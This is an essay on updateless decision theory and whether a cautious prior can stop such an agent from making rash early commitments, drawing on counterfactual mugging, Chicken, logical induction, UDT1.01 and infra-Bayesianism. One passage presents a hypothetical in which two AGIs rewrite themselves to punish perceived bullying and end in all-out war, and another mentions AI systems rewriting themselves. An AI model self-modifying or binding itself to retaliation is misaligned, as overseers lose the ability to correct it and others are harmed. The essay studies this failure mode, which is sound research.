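# Whether a cautious prior can keep an updateless agent from making bad commitments early

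## Updateless agents and the danger of committing too early

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a rule for making choices under uncertainty. Under most theories of rational choice, an agent revises its beliefs as evidence comes in, then takes the action that looks best by the revised beliefs. An updateless agent instead follows the overall plan that looked best before the evidence came in, whatever it has learned since. The rule grew out of discussions in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and most writing on it is still in forum posts. UDT does well where other agents can predict an agent's behavior. But if an updateless agent's starting beliefs are bad, it stays bound to plans it made when it knew very little. One proposed remedy keeps the rule but changes the starting beliefs so that nearly every early commitment looks worse than waiting.

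A *prior* is the probabilities an agent assigns before the observations or reasoning in question. A *policy* is a plan that specifies what to do after each possible sequence of observations. A *pre-commitment* fixes a future action now, so that nothing the agent learns later can change it.

With these, UDT takes one line. Let U(o) be the utility of an outcome o, a number for how good it is, and let P(o | π) be the probability, by the prior, that o comes about if the agent follows policy π. UDT is the instruction to follow the policy that maximises

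EU(π) = Σₒ P(o | π) × U(o).

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, write the rule in essentially this form. After an observation, an ordinary agent drops every outcome the observation excludes and then compares its actions. An updateless agent keeps those outcomes in the sum and uses the observation only to determine which part of its policy now applies.

Wei Dai first set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes the agent as a program that knows its own source code. The program receives a string of memories and sense data and returns a string as its decision. To choose, it considers how all the programs it cares about, including the universe, would run if it returned each possible output. It never sets the probability of a world to zero and rescales the rest. In Wei Dai's first version, the agent picked the best output for the input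 it had received. In a 2010 revision, it chose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, which is a policy in the sense above.

### Paying for a lost coin toss

The standard test case comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, a being who predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of this after the coin has landed tails.

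Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, an agent that updates gives heads a probability of zero. All that remains is a choice between losing $100 and keeping it, so the agent refuses. Nesov closes off the usual reasons for paying anyway. Omega will never return, so there is no reputation to protect, and the coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel world in which some other copy collects the money.

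The two best-known decision theories both lead to refusal. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how good the news of taking them would be. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page notes that agents following either theory would have agreed to the deal if someone had offered it before the toss. They therefore lack dynamic consistency, the property that an agent's later choices match the plan its earlier self preferred. A pre-commitment would get them to pay. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it fails to pay Omega, but an agent can't sign a contract about a game it hasn't heard of. The updateless agent pays without a contract because it bases its decision on the calculation from before the toss.

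Many people find this absurd at first. One commenter under Nesov's post replied with the reverse case, in which Omega tells someone that it would have given them $10,000 if it hadn't foreseen that they would refuse to pay. Anyone in that position would wish they were the sort of person who pays.

The same structure appears in more realistic settings, wherever one person is good at predicting another. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they treat as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, under a scoring rule that makes honesty his best strategy, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar whenever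 she draws high, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. An Alice who decides after seeing her card will always show a low one, which also gives away her high cards. An updateless Alice can keep every card hidden and lose less on average.

Stability is also an argument for the theory, and one reason it interests people who think about AI. The LessWrong page points out that a dynamically inconsistent AI system has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it keeps to its plans, and calls such self-modification inherently risky. A system that already acts on the plan it would have wanted doesn't have this reason to modify itself.

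Whether an updateless agent should pay Omega depends on its prior. Another commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet one or the other, and its prior gives No-mega a probability of q. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying gains an expected $4,950 × (1 − q) from Omega and loses an expected $10,000 × q from No-mega, so paying is better only while q is below about 33 per cent. A strictly updateless agent does not revise q when Omega arrives, since the arrival is itself an observation. Two agents with the same goals and decision theory, facing the same Omega, can therefore rightly do opposite things if their priors differ.

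### Many commitments at once

An updateless agent adopts a policy that specifies what to do in every circumstance it might ever meet. Kokotajlo (2019) therefore concludes in *The Commitment Races problem* that "going updateless is like making a bunch of commitments all at once". Someone who signs a contract with a penalty clause commits to one act in one circumstance, which they have presumably thought about, whereas most of the updateless agent's commitments concern situations it hasn't thought about at all.

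Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a variant that shows how tightly an updateless agent's commitments bind it. The agent pays Omega, and a week later Omega returns with the same request, based on the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives that coin even odds, so its calculation comes out the same and it pays again. After a year of weekly visits, it has paid $5,200 over a single toss that it knew all along it had lost.

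That may still be the right thing to do if the even odds were sound and the offer on the other side was just as generous each week. But the agent can only use the prior itself to judge whether the odds were sound. Demski and Garrabrant add that the scheme "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations", which no agent smaller than its world can do.

### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

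So far the agent has been uncertain about a coin toss. It may also be uncertain about mathematics, which is more awkward for an updateless agent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the difference with the example of someone who knows a computer's program but not its output. If the output depends on a coin toss they did not see, they have *empirical uncertainty*, which thinking cannot remove. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and they have not done the calculation, they have *logical uncertainty*. This is uncertainty about what follows from facts they already have, and they can resolve it by thinking alone.

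Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every mathematical truth, a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit as of that sum. Real reasoners are not, so they need some way to assign sensible probabilities to the digit until they work it out.

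A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that does this. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market in which each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the algorithm's current probability. The prices must be good enough that no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and takes limited risk can make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove from this condition alone that the algorithm learns to give about 10 per cent to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, picks up patterns long before it can check them, and comes to treat its later probabilities as more reliable than its present ones. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and they call the algorithm impractical.

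Now suppose Omega bases its offer on the parity of that digit instead of a coin toss. An agent that has calculated the digit and found that it lost is in the same position as the agent that lost the toss. If it is updateless about logic as well as about coins, it pays, because it still acts on the even odds it assigned before calculating. Its prior is then whatever it believed before it thought. A logical inductor that has run for only a moment may have bad probabilities for almost everything, including what other agents' programs will do and which strategies are wise. Wei Dai left this problem open in 2009, giving the agent an unexplained "mathematical intuition subroutine" as a placeholder. Someone still has to decide how long the agent should think before it fixes its policy, and Kokotajlo says real agents cannot avoid this choice.

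### Chicken against a predictor

The game of Chicken shows how a poor prior does damage. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 1 and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0. If both dare, they crash and each gets −10.

Macé and colleagues use a version with slightly different numbers, in which one driver can predict the other. The predictor works out the agent's policy and moves first. The agent sees that move and then makes its own. The agent has four possible policies, and the predictor gives its best reply to each.

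| The agent's policy | The predictor's best reply | Payoff to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, whatever the predictor does | Swerve | 1 |
| Do the same as the predictor | Swerve | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the predictor | Dare | −1 |
| Swerve, whatever the predictor does | Dare | −1 |

An agent that updates will end up in the third row. Once it has seen the predictor dare, it can lose 1 by swerving or 10 by crashing, so it swerves. The predictor knows this and therefore dares. The updateless agent compares whole policies, chooses the first row and wins. As with Omega, it gains in one situation because it is willing to accept a loss in another.

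Macé and colleagues then add a second type of opponent, a "crazy" one who dares whatever the agent's policy. Let p be the prior probability of meeting this type. Always daring is now worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10, or 1 − 11p. Swerving whenever the other driver dares is worth −1 against either type. The two policies are worth the same when p = 2/11, about 18 per cent. An updateless agent commits to daring if p is lower than this and swerves if it is higher.

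Take an agent whose prior puts p at 1 per cent. By its own reckoning, always daring is worth 0.89, and it commits. Suppose that on this road half the drivers are in fact of the crazy type. The policy is then really worth −4.5 a game, against −1 for the policy it turned down. What is more, the agent is in a position to know better before it crashes. An ordinary predictor would have foreseen the policy and swerved, so the sight of the other car driving on proves that this is the other type. The agent drives on all the same. It is doing just what it did when it paid Omega after a lost toss, and the only thing wrong is the 1 per cent. (Macé and colleagues are most concerned with a harder case, in which the agent had never conceived of such a driver and so had given it no probability at all.)

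### Two definitions of bullying

In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broadly human-like range, each think briefly about game theory. Each sees that others might try to extort it, and rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. To decide what counts as bullying, each needs a standard for a fair demand. One adopts the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other adopts the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

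For example, two parties must divide 100 units of some resource, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use any amount, the second at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, which is 100 for the first and 50 for the second, so each gets two thirds of that, about 67 and 33. Suppose the first party has vowed to punish departures from Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to punish departures from Nash. The first asks for 67 and the second for 50. Each considers its own request modest and the other's bullying, and each has bound itself to retaliate. If they had adopted each other's standards, the first would have asked for 50 and the second for 33, and both requests could have been met.

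Neither agent was malicious or stupid in any ordinary sense, and a little more thought would have turned up the second definition. Kokotajlo considers the objection that capable agents would foresee such an outcome, and replies that agents who can influence others by committing first are under pressure to commit before they have finished thinking. He does not claim that such disasters are the default, and says he is not certain that the problem is a big one. He reports that when he first learned of updatelessness some years earlier, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

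In the Chicken example, an agent with the same decision theory would have swerved when the other car kept coming if its prior had given the crazy driver a probability above 2/11. The two bargainers are in a worse position because they were wrong about something they had not yet thought about. Could a well-chosen prior have prevented their war too, by making the vow look worse than waiting?

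## The view that the right prior is enough

UDT did not require the two bargainers to commit early. One available policy is to think for a while, find out what the other agents want, and then do what seems best. If this policy ranks highest under the agent's prior, the agent waits, and it is still updateless. On this view, an updateless agent that commits to something foolish had a foolish prior, and the solution is to give it a better prior rather than change the decision theory.

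Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early writing on decision theory prompted Wei Dai to develop UDT, defended part of this view in a reply to Martín Soto, a critic of updatelessness. Soto's essay had described updateless agents as scared of learning too much. Yudkowsky did not recognise the theory in a description of agents "refusing to learn things or being terrified of information". He says that learning, for an updateless agent, means reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. The agent may then pass up the action that would be best if only the actual branch of events counted, but it never has to stay ignorant to keep its plans consistent. He makes an exception for cases where a perverse agent punishes it specifically for having learned.

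A variant of Newcomb's problem shows what he means. A predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. The agent may look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* notes that, under evidential decision theory, the agent should not look. An agent following that theory would take both boxes after seeing the contents, whatever they were, so the predictor would have left the closed box empty. An updateless agent can look without losing anything, because its policy is to leave the $1,000 whatever it sees, and so the predictor will have put the million in the closed box.

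Soto accepted the point and said he had exaggerated for the sake of illustration. He still worries about which future actions should depend on which information. More dependence lets an agent respond well to what it finds, but it can also give other agents something to exploit. He says no rule settles this for every agent regardless of its beliefs. The agent's prior has to settle it in advance, and different priors will give different answers. Soto meant this as a difficulty, but it also supports his opponents' view, because whoever chooses the prior can then choose how much the agent leaves to its later self.

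A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* made the case more bluntly. Demski had argued that a broad prior will contain strange imaginary worlds that continue to determine what an updateless agent does. The commenter asked why this was a problem for UDT in particular. An ordinary agent that updates might start out almost certain that God will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. The natural explanation is a bad prior, so the commenter asked why "good" or "reasonable" priors wouldn't solve the problem for UDT too. Demski replied that the updateless agent has it worse, because only an agent that updates can use evidence to reduce its confidence in a bad hypothesis. That makes a bad prior more harmful for an updateless agent, but it doesn't show that a good prior is unattainable.

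### Trusting beliefs one does not yet have

In Demski's post, an imaginary Interlocutor argues for the orthodox position. He says UDT departs from the best play in the actual branch only when it has a good reason, because the expected gain in other branches is larger under its prior. He adds that an agent has no choice but to trust its prior, since the prior is the most accurate description of reality the agent can give.

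Demski objects that an agent can rate other beliefs above its own, so long as it does not know in detail what they are. Alice can think Bob's beliefs more accurate than hers because he has more information, and she can think the same of her own later beliefs. The Interlocutor agrees, and points out that probability theory can already express this kind of trust through the *reflection principle*, under which Alice gives a statement probability q now if she learns that her later self will give it probability q. An agent whose prior has this property will use better beliefs as soon as it gets them, so it needs no separate procedure for replacing its prior. Demski doubts that a prior could be large enough to represent every set of beliefs the agent might later hold. But the exchange establishes that an agent's present beliefs can make it confident that it should act on other beliefs instead,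 which a cautious prior requires.

The Interlocutor also warns that an agent which updates has a reason to rewrite itself as an updateless one. Demski replied in 2024 that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that UDT avoids rewriting itself either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport then proved it in *Understanding Trust* (2025) for the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on the outward behavior it leads to. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behavior without it. For example, a robot can pretend to take a soldering iron to its circuits and then act as the altered robot would have acted. Under the fairness assumption, the two policies have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

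Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying", because a single calculation fixes every choice and the earlier agent never has to trust a later one. They also prove a version for UDT as Wei Dai first wrote it, which picks one action at a time, but only by assuming that the agent's separate choices never work against each other. Neither theorem requires a good prior. The driver who gave the crazy type a probability of 1 per cent has no wish to modify itself, but it still crashes. So an agent will wait only if its prior favors waiting.

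### Why a later choice is usually worth more

The argument for waiting comes from *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts in which a pseudonymous researcher tries to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. *Deferral* means leaving a choice to one's later, better-informed self. Let V(a) be the expected utility the agent will assign to action a after thinking longer. The agent does not know V(a) yet, but it has expectations about it, and E stands for an expectation under its present beliefs.

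Whatever the later estimates turn out to be, the largest of them is at least as large as the estimate for any particular action. This remains true when the agent averages over everything it might come to think:

E[maxₐ V(a)] ≥ maxₐ E[V(a)].

The left side is the value the agent expects from choosing later. The right side is the value of choosing now, provided that the agent's present estimate of each action equals its expected later estimate. This is a normal consistency requirement, since an agent that expects to raise its estimate of an action later should raise it now.

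For example, suppose there are two equally likely states of the world and two actions, and thinking will reveal which state is actual.

| | First state | Second state | Expected value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Commit to B | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Think, then choose | 10 | 8 | 9 |

An agent that must choose now takes A and expects 5. An agent that waits to learn the state will take A in the first state and B in the second, and expects 9. Waiting may reduce this payoff, perhaps because a rival takes advantage of an agent it can see is undecided, but waiting is still better if the loss is less than 4. If A were the better action in both states, learning the state would not change the agent's choice, so any loss would make waiting worse than choosing now.

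Diffractor says that logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, converge on the view that it is better to think longer before deciding, if the set of actions is small enough and some further assumptions hold. This depends on their trust in their later beliefs, which is hard to achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues recall that Gödel showed that a system that reasons only by formal proof cannot have strong forms of self-trust. But the convergence happens in the long run, and the worry about early commitments concerns agents that have barely started to think. Their prior would have to include a preference for waiting from the beginning.

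### An older theorem about evidence

Decision theorists have known the same inequality for much longer as a result about the value of information. They usually cite a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) retells the puzzle. Someone wants to bet on a horse called Eclipse. They know that the champion jockey will ride it, along with many other relevant facts. One theory treats probability as a logical relation between a statement and some body of evidence, so the odds given the jockey alone are just as correct as the odds given everything the bettor knows. The puzzle is why it is better to bet using the odds based on all the evidence.

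Good answered that a free observation is worth making before choosing. For each possible result, the agent will take whatever action is best given that result. Good weighted the values of these actions by the probabilities of the results, and proved that the total is never less than the value of the best uninformed choice. It is greater if the result might change what the agent does.

Others had found the theorem before him. Ramsey proved that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that went unpublished for decades after his death in 1930. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and that L. J. Savage independently proved the theorem in 1954.

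Good's theorem supports deferral, but it describes an easier case than the one an updateless agent faces early on. It assumes that the agent can list the possible results of its observation and knows how it would respond to each, whereas an agent that has yet to think cannot list its future thoughts. The theorem also requires exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, who may only be able to say that a probability lies within some range. An agent that knows very little may well have such beliefs.

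### Where the argument can fail

Diffractor's derivation needs an assumption that Good could take for granted. For each action a, deciding on a now must be worth no more than the agent's expectation of V(a) if it defers, so an action must not lose value just because the agent chooses it later. Diffractor calls this the most critical and dubious assumption in the argument and describes two cases where it fails.

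An agent can gain by committing early when its opponent can see its current commitments but can't predict what it will decide later. Suppose a driver in the game of Chicken swerves if the agent has visibly committed to driving on, and otherwise drives on. The agent gets 1 if it commits and −1 if it waits. A better predictor would be less of a problem, because it could foresee that the agent would drive on after thinking about it, and would swerve without seeing a commitment.

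*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* has a similar case, in which a predictor responds to whether someone looks for information. She guesses whether a person will look out of the window to see if it is raining before they choose between a black box and a white one. If she expects them to look, she puts $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. If she expects them not to, she puts $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. Someone who follows causal decision theory and thinks the two predictions equally likely expects $1 from taking the white box without looking. If they look, they will conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box, which is worth 50 cents by the odds they held before looking. An updateless agent, which takes into account how the predictor responds to its policy, expects $2 if it doesn't look and $1 if it does. Both do better not to look, although looking is free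 and the weather has nothing to do with the boxes. The predictor is the sort of agent that Yudkowsky made an exception for.

The other case is a later self whose estimates are predictably wrong. Suppose, in the earlier example with two actions worth 10 or 0 and 0 or 8, that the agent's thinking will end in a firm conclusion about which state it is in, but the conclusion will be no better than a coin toss. The later self will expect to do very well, but it will take each action half the time in either state and average 4.5. The agent would do better to commit to A now and average 5. If a conclusion is correct with the same probability r in either state, acting on it is worth 9r, which is better than committing to A only when r is above 5/9, about 56 per cent. A sensible later self would notice that its conclusions were unreliable and allow for this, so the danger arises when the agent can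 foresee that its later self will not notice.

### How UDT1.01 makes its promises

Demski credits Diffractor with some progress on the problem of combining UDT with learning. The decision rule in UDT1.01 defers by default and makes room for the exceptions. When the agent considers an action, it adds up four kinds of term:

- *Causal* effects are the ordinary consequences of the action for the future.
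- *Retrocausal* effects are effects on the agent's past. They arise when someone predicted the action earlier and behaved accordingly, as the first driver does in Chicken.
- *Acausal* effects fall on branches of events that the agent is not in, such as the $10,000 that Omega pays if the coin lands heads.
- A correction applies where an earlier self expected the later one to go wrong, because early commitments have a power of their own that the later self would leave out of account.

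Diffractor had not planned the correction, which turned up when the algebra was worked through.

The agent also needs to know whose beliefs to use when it estimates these effects. For causal effects, it uses its own current beliefs. For a retrocausal effect, it uses the beliefs of the past self that expected the decision to affect it. For an acausal effect, it uses the beliefs of the latest past self that did not yet know the outcome. In both of the last two cases, this is the most recent self that could still have made a useful commitment.

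Each of the other candidates has a problem. A self in an alternative history could never have bound this agent, and if the histories differ over a digit of π, there may be no fact about what that self would have believed. The agent has no access to its future beliefs. A more recent past self already knows how the coin landed and sees no point in paying. A more distant past self would say that it could always learn more first and commit later.

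UDT1.01 would have saved the driver in the earlier example if the driver had some experience of the road. Suppose it has learned that crazy drivers make up half the traffic. Plain UDT still uses the original estimate of 1 per cent. UDT1.01 uses what the agent believed just before it saw the other driver's move, which is 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, swerving is the better policy, so the agent swerves. The agent still pays Omega after losing the coin toss, because it gave the coin even odds just before it learned the result.

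Its promises are soft, because all the terms go into one sum and a large enough causal effect can outweigh the rest. In Diffractor's example, a promise made with one life at stake need not hold when the whole world is at stake. But if some clever plan would keep the promise while sacrificing less than the value of one life, the agent follows that plan instead of breaking the promise. If the agent thinks that predictors and links between branches rarely matter, it will probably make most of its decisions based on ordinary consequences. The two bargainers, by contrast, had made promises that held however much harm the war did.

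UDT1.01 is unfinished. Diffractor describes the assumptions behind its optimality as concerningly strong, and could not get it to work with a logical inductor supplying the beliefs. The series was planned as ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but its page lists five. UDT1.01 also isn't simply UDT with a better prior, since the agent consults beliefs more recent than its first ones. But the agent passes over its most distant selves for a reason those selves would give, that the commitment could wait until they knew more. An agent whose original prior implied this could follow plain UDT and behave in much the same way.

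### What a cautious prior has to believe

A *conservative prior* is one that ranks policies which let later learning decide above policies which fix actions early, except in a few well-understood cases. Diffractor's argument shows what such a prior must contain. Take any action a that the agent might commit to now. Deferral beats it when

E[maxₐ V(a)] − E[V(a)] > (value of committing to a now) − E[V(a)].

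The left side is the gain from being able to choose later. The right side is the premium for committing early, which is zero when nobody reacts to the timing. In the two-state example, the gain is 4.

In the game of Chicken against an opponent who responds only to visible commitments, the premium is 11, because committing to drive on is worth 1 and driving on after waiting means a crash worth −10. The gain from choosing later is 9, because an agent that waits can swerve and lose only 1 instead of 10. The premium exceeds the gain by 2, so the agent should commit.

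Any expected loss from the later self's mistakes, under the prior, is subtracted from the left side. A conservative prior must therefore imply that further thought could change the choice and that the later self will mostly judge well. It must also imply that opponents who reward only early, visible commitments are rare, or that the agent can recognise them when it meets them.

The bargaining example shows how strong these beliefs have to be. The first bargainer could claim about 67 of the 100 units under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose that by waiting it would get at least the 50 that the Nash solution allows, and that an early vow would get it 67 unless the vow led to war, in which case it would get nothing. The vow is then the better choice only if the agent's prior probability that it leads to war is less than about one in four. An agent that has never heard of the Nash solution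 can still hold back, but only if it gives a probability of about a quarter or more to the possibility that the other party has sworn to a standard of fairness it hasn't thought of. A prior that covers only the standards the agent can already name gives that possibility zero probability.

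## Ways to build caution into a prior

Nobody has published a finished design for a conservative prior, but several existing ideas could supply parts of one. Demski proposed bargaining between hypotheses to repair UDT. The other ideas come from people with different aims and need some adaptation to apply to early commitments.

### A catch-all for the unforeseen

The bargainer that had never heard of the Nash solution needed to assign a probability of about a quarter to standards of fairness it had not thought of. It could assign that probability to a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that none of the possibilities the agent has thought of is right. Philosophers of science use catch-alls to reserve probability for theories nobody has invented yet, and writers on commitment races have suggested them for agents that may have overlooked some kind of opponent.

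The driver in the earlier Chicken example knows about opponents who predict its policy and respond to incentives. It assigns probability q to the catch-all hypothesis that its opponent is of some unforeseen kind, and assumes that such an opponent will dare whatever the driver's policy is.

| The agent's policy | Against an opponent who responds to incentives | Against one who dares regardless | Expected payoff |
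|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to daring | 1 | −10 | 1 − 11q |
| Always yield | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Learn the opponent's type, and dare only if they respond to incentives | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2q |

The threshold between the first two policies is still 2/11. Learning first has an expected payoff 9q higher than committing, so if learning is reliable and doesn't reduce the payoff, the agent waits whenever q is above zero. With q at 1 per cent, the agent expects 0.98 from learning first and 0.89 from committing, so it commits if learning reduces its payoff by more than 0.09. If ordinary opponents can pass for stubborn ones, learning first yields −1 against everybody.

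More generally, let g be what committing gains over waiting if the agent's named hypotheses are complete, and let L be what it loses if the catch-all is true. Waiting is better when

q > g / (g + L).

This gives 2/11 for the driver, where g is 2 and L is 9, and about a quarter for the bargainer, where g is 17 and L is 50.

Nothing fixes the value of q or L. One simple rule is to spread probability evenly over the types of opponent, which Macé and colleagues use as an example while acknowledging that it is unrealistic. Under this rule, an agent that can name four types, all responsive, gives the catch-all a probability of 1/5 and prefers yielding to committing. If the agent splits one of the four into two subtypes, the catch-all's probability falls to 1/6 and the agent commits. L is also unsettled, because an opponent of an unforeseen kind might just as well punish anyone who hesitates, in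 which case a larger q makes committing look better.

The difficulty is that a catch-all has no content other than "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses", as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) write in *New theory about old evidence*. They describe a food inspector who thinks each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all five are positive, which even in a careless kitchen would happen only once in 3,125 times. She then suspects that her test strips were contaminated. If she had included contamination as a hypothesis beforehand, with a probability of 1 per cent and the rest divided evenly between the other two, the five results would have raised it to about 98 per cent. But a catch-all doesn't imply any particular chance of five positive results, and for the same reason it doesn't imply any particular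 payoff for a commitment.

Wenmackers and Romeijn report that the philosopher Abner Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior. An updateless agent that took this advice could not complete its sum. John Earman, another philosopher, objected that if new theories draw their initial probabilities from the catch-all, later theories will get less and less. This is a particular problem for an agent worried about early commitments, because the possibilities it would take longest to think of would have the least influence on its policy. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the objection by representing the catch-all with a set of probabilities instead of a single number, but then q could be almost anything, and the agent needs a further rule to choose a policy.

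*How to specially process the special meta-hypothesis 'all-other-hypotheses'* discusses a more informal approach from Yudkowsky, who suggests checking whether all one's hypotheses are doing worse than they predicted they would, and in some difficult problems shifting towards "general pessimism and gloom". An updateless agent could make the check part of its policy and drop a commitment if something happened that all its hypotheses had ruled out, although a predictor who knew this could cause such an event on purpose. General pessimism is less useful, because if the agent lowers its expectations of every policy by the same amount, the policies' ranking doesn't change.

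### Trust in later beliefs

A prior can also favor waiting because it includes trust in what the agent will believe later. The reflection principle puts this as

P₀(X | P₁(X) = r) = r,

where P₀ stands for the agent's present probabilities and P₁ for its later ones. Demski's Interlocutor used this principle to defend UDT, but it also affects when an agent commits.

Suppose the driver now gives crazy opponents a probability of 1 per cent. It could study the traffic first, which it thinks has a 2 per cent chance of raising its estimate to 50 per cent and a 98 per cent chance of lowering it to zero. Committing immediately has an expected payoff of 0.89, as before. If the driver studies first, it will commit if the estimate falls to zero, for a payoff of 1, and yield if the estimate rises, for a payoff of −1. The expected payoff is then 0.96, so the driver will wait if waiting reduces its payoff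 by less than 0.07.

Trust alone doesn't guarantee even this. An agent that expects its estimate to stay below 2/11 whatever it learns has no reason to wait, because it will make the same decision either way. The principle also can't correct a bad estimate, since it requires the possible later estimates to average to the present one. Even if half the drivers are crazy, this agent thinks it has only a 2 per cent chance of finding that out.

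An agent can also trust only some beliefs in this way. The Interlocutor cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein showing that an agent that rates possible beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions tends to rate its own highest. This doesn't apply to its later beliefs because it doesn't yet know their details, but to plan for them it has to represent what they might be.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raises an objection about size. An agent can consider every way its later beliefs might turn out only if those beliefs fit inside its present ones, but the later self may be at least as large as the earlier one. Suppose the later self has views on just ten statements and rounds each probability to the nearest per cent. That allows about 10²⁰ combinations, and the earlier self would need a probability and a plan for each.

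The Interlocutor takes this to mean that updating saves computing power, because adopting new beliefs requires less of it than planning in advance for all the beliefs one might adopt. Demski accepts that as one way to think about it, but worries that it still treats UDT as the ideal that smaller agents approximate. An agent could also rely on a summary, such as the expectation that an hour's thought improves its decisions by a certain amount. But an agent that has just started thinking has no record to base a summary on, so its designers would have to supply one.

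An agent that trusts its next self still needs that self to avoid rushing into a commitment. Demski and colleagues make a similar point about proofs that an agent will keep its decision theory. Such a proof fails unless every property it relies on also persists over time.

### Planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 for agents that are too small to model their world. It deals with both the size problem and the missing q, though it was not meant as a cure for early commitments. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of possible environments without saying how likely each one is. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, which gives no grounds for any particular probability. The agent works out each policy's worst result across the set and follows the policy whose worst result is best.

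Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. They represent each member of the set by a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If f is the payoff of a history, the member's value is

λ × E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent goes by the lowest value in the set. At the start, λ is usually 1 and b is 0. After an observation, each member changes as follows:

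(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the payoff function. The first part keeps the histories that are still possible, without scaling their probabilities back up to a total of 1. The second part adds the expected payoff of the excluded histories to the offset. The agent then applies the same rescaling to the whole set, which doesn't affect its choice.

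The offset keeps the agent to its original plan. Suppose there are two possible environments, and in both a signal arrives with probability one half. If it arrives, the agent must choose X or Y.

| | Payoff if no signal arrives | X after the signal | Y after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Second environment | 0 | 8 | 5 |

Before the signal, a plan to choose X is worth 5 in the first environment and 4 in the second, so its worst case is 4. A plan to choose Y is worth 7 and 2.5, so its worst case is 2.5. The agent therefore plans to choose X. If it just dropped the excluded histories once the signal arrived, the worst case would be 0 for X and 4 for Y, and it would switch to Y. The infra-Bayesian update instead gives the first environment an offset of 5 and the second no offset, and gives both a scale of one half. X and Y then have the same values as before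 the signal, so the agent keeps to X.

An infra-Bayesian agent is therefore updateless in much the same sense as UDT. In Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the closed box and $1 in the open one, the agent that Aryal and colleagues built takes only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55 per cent, which is the best policy. But the update preserves a rash plan just as well as a careful one, so any caution has to come from planning for the worst case.

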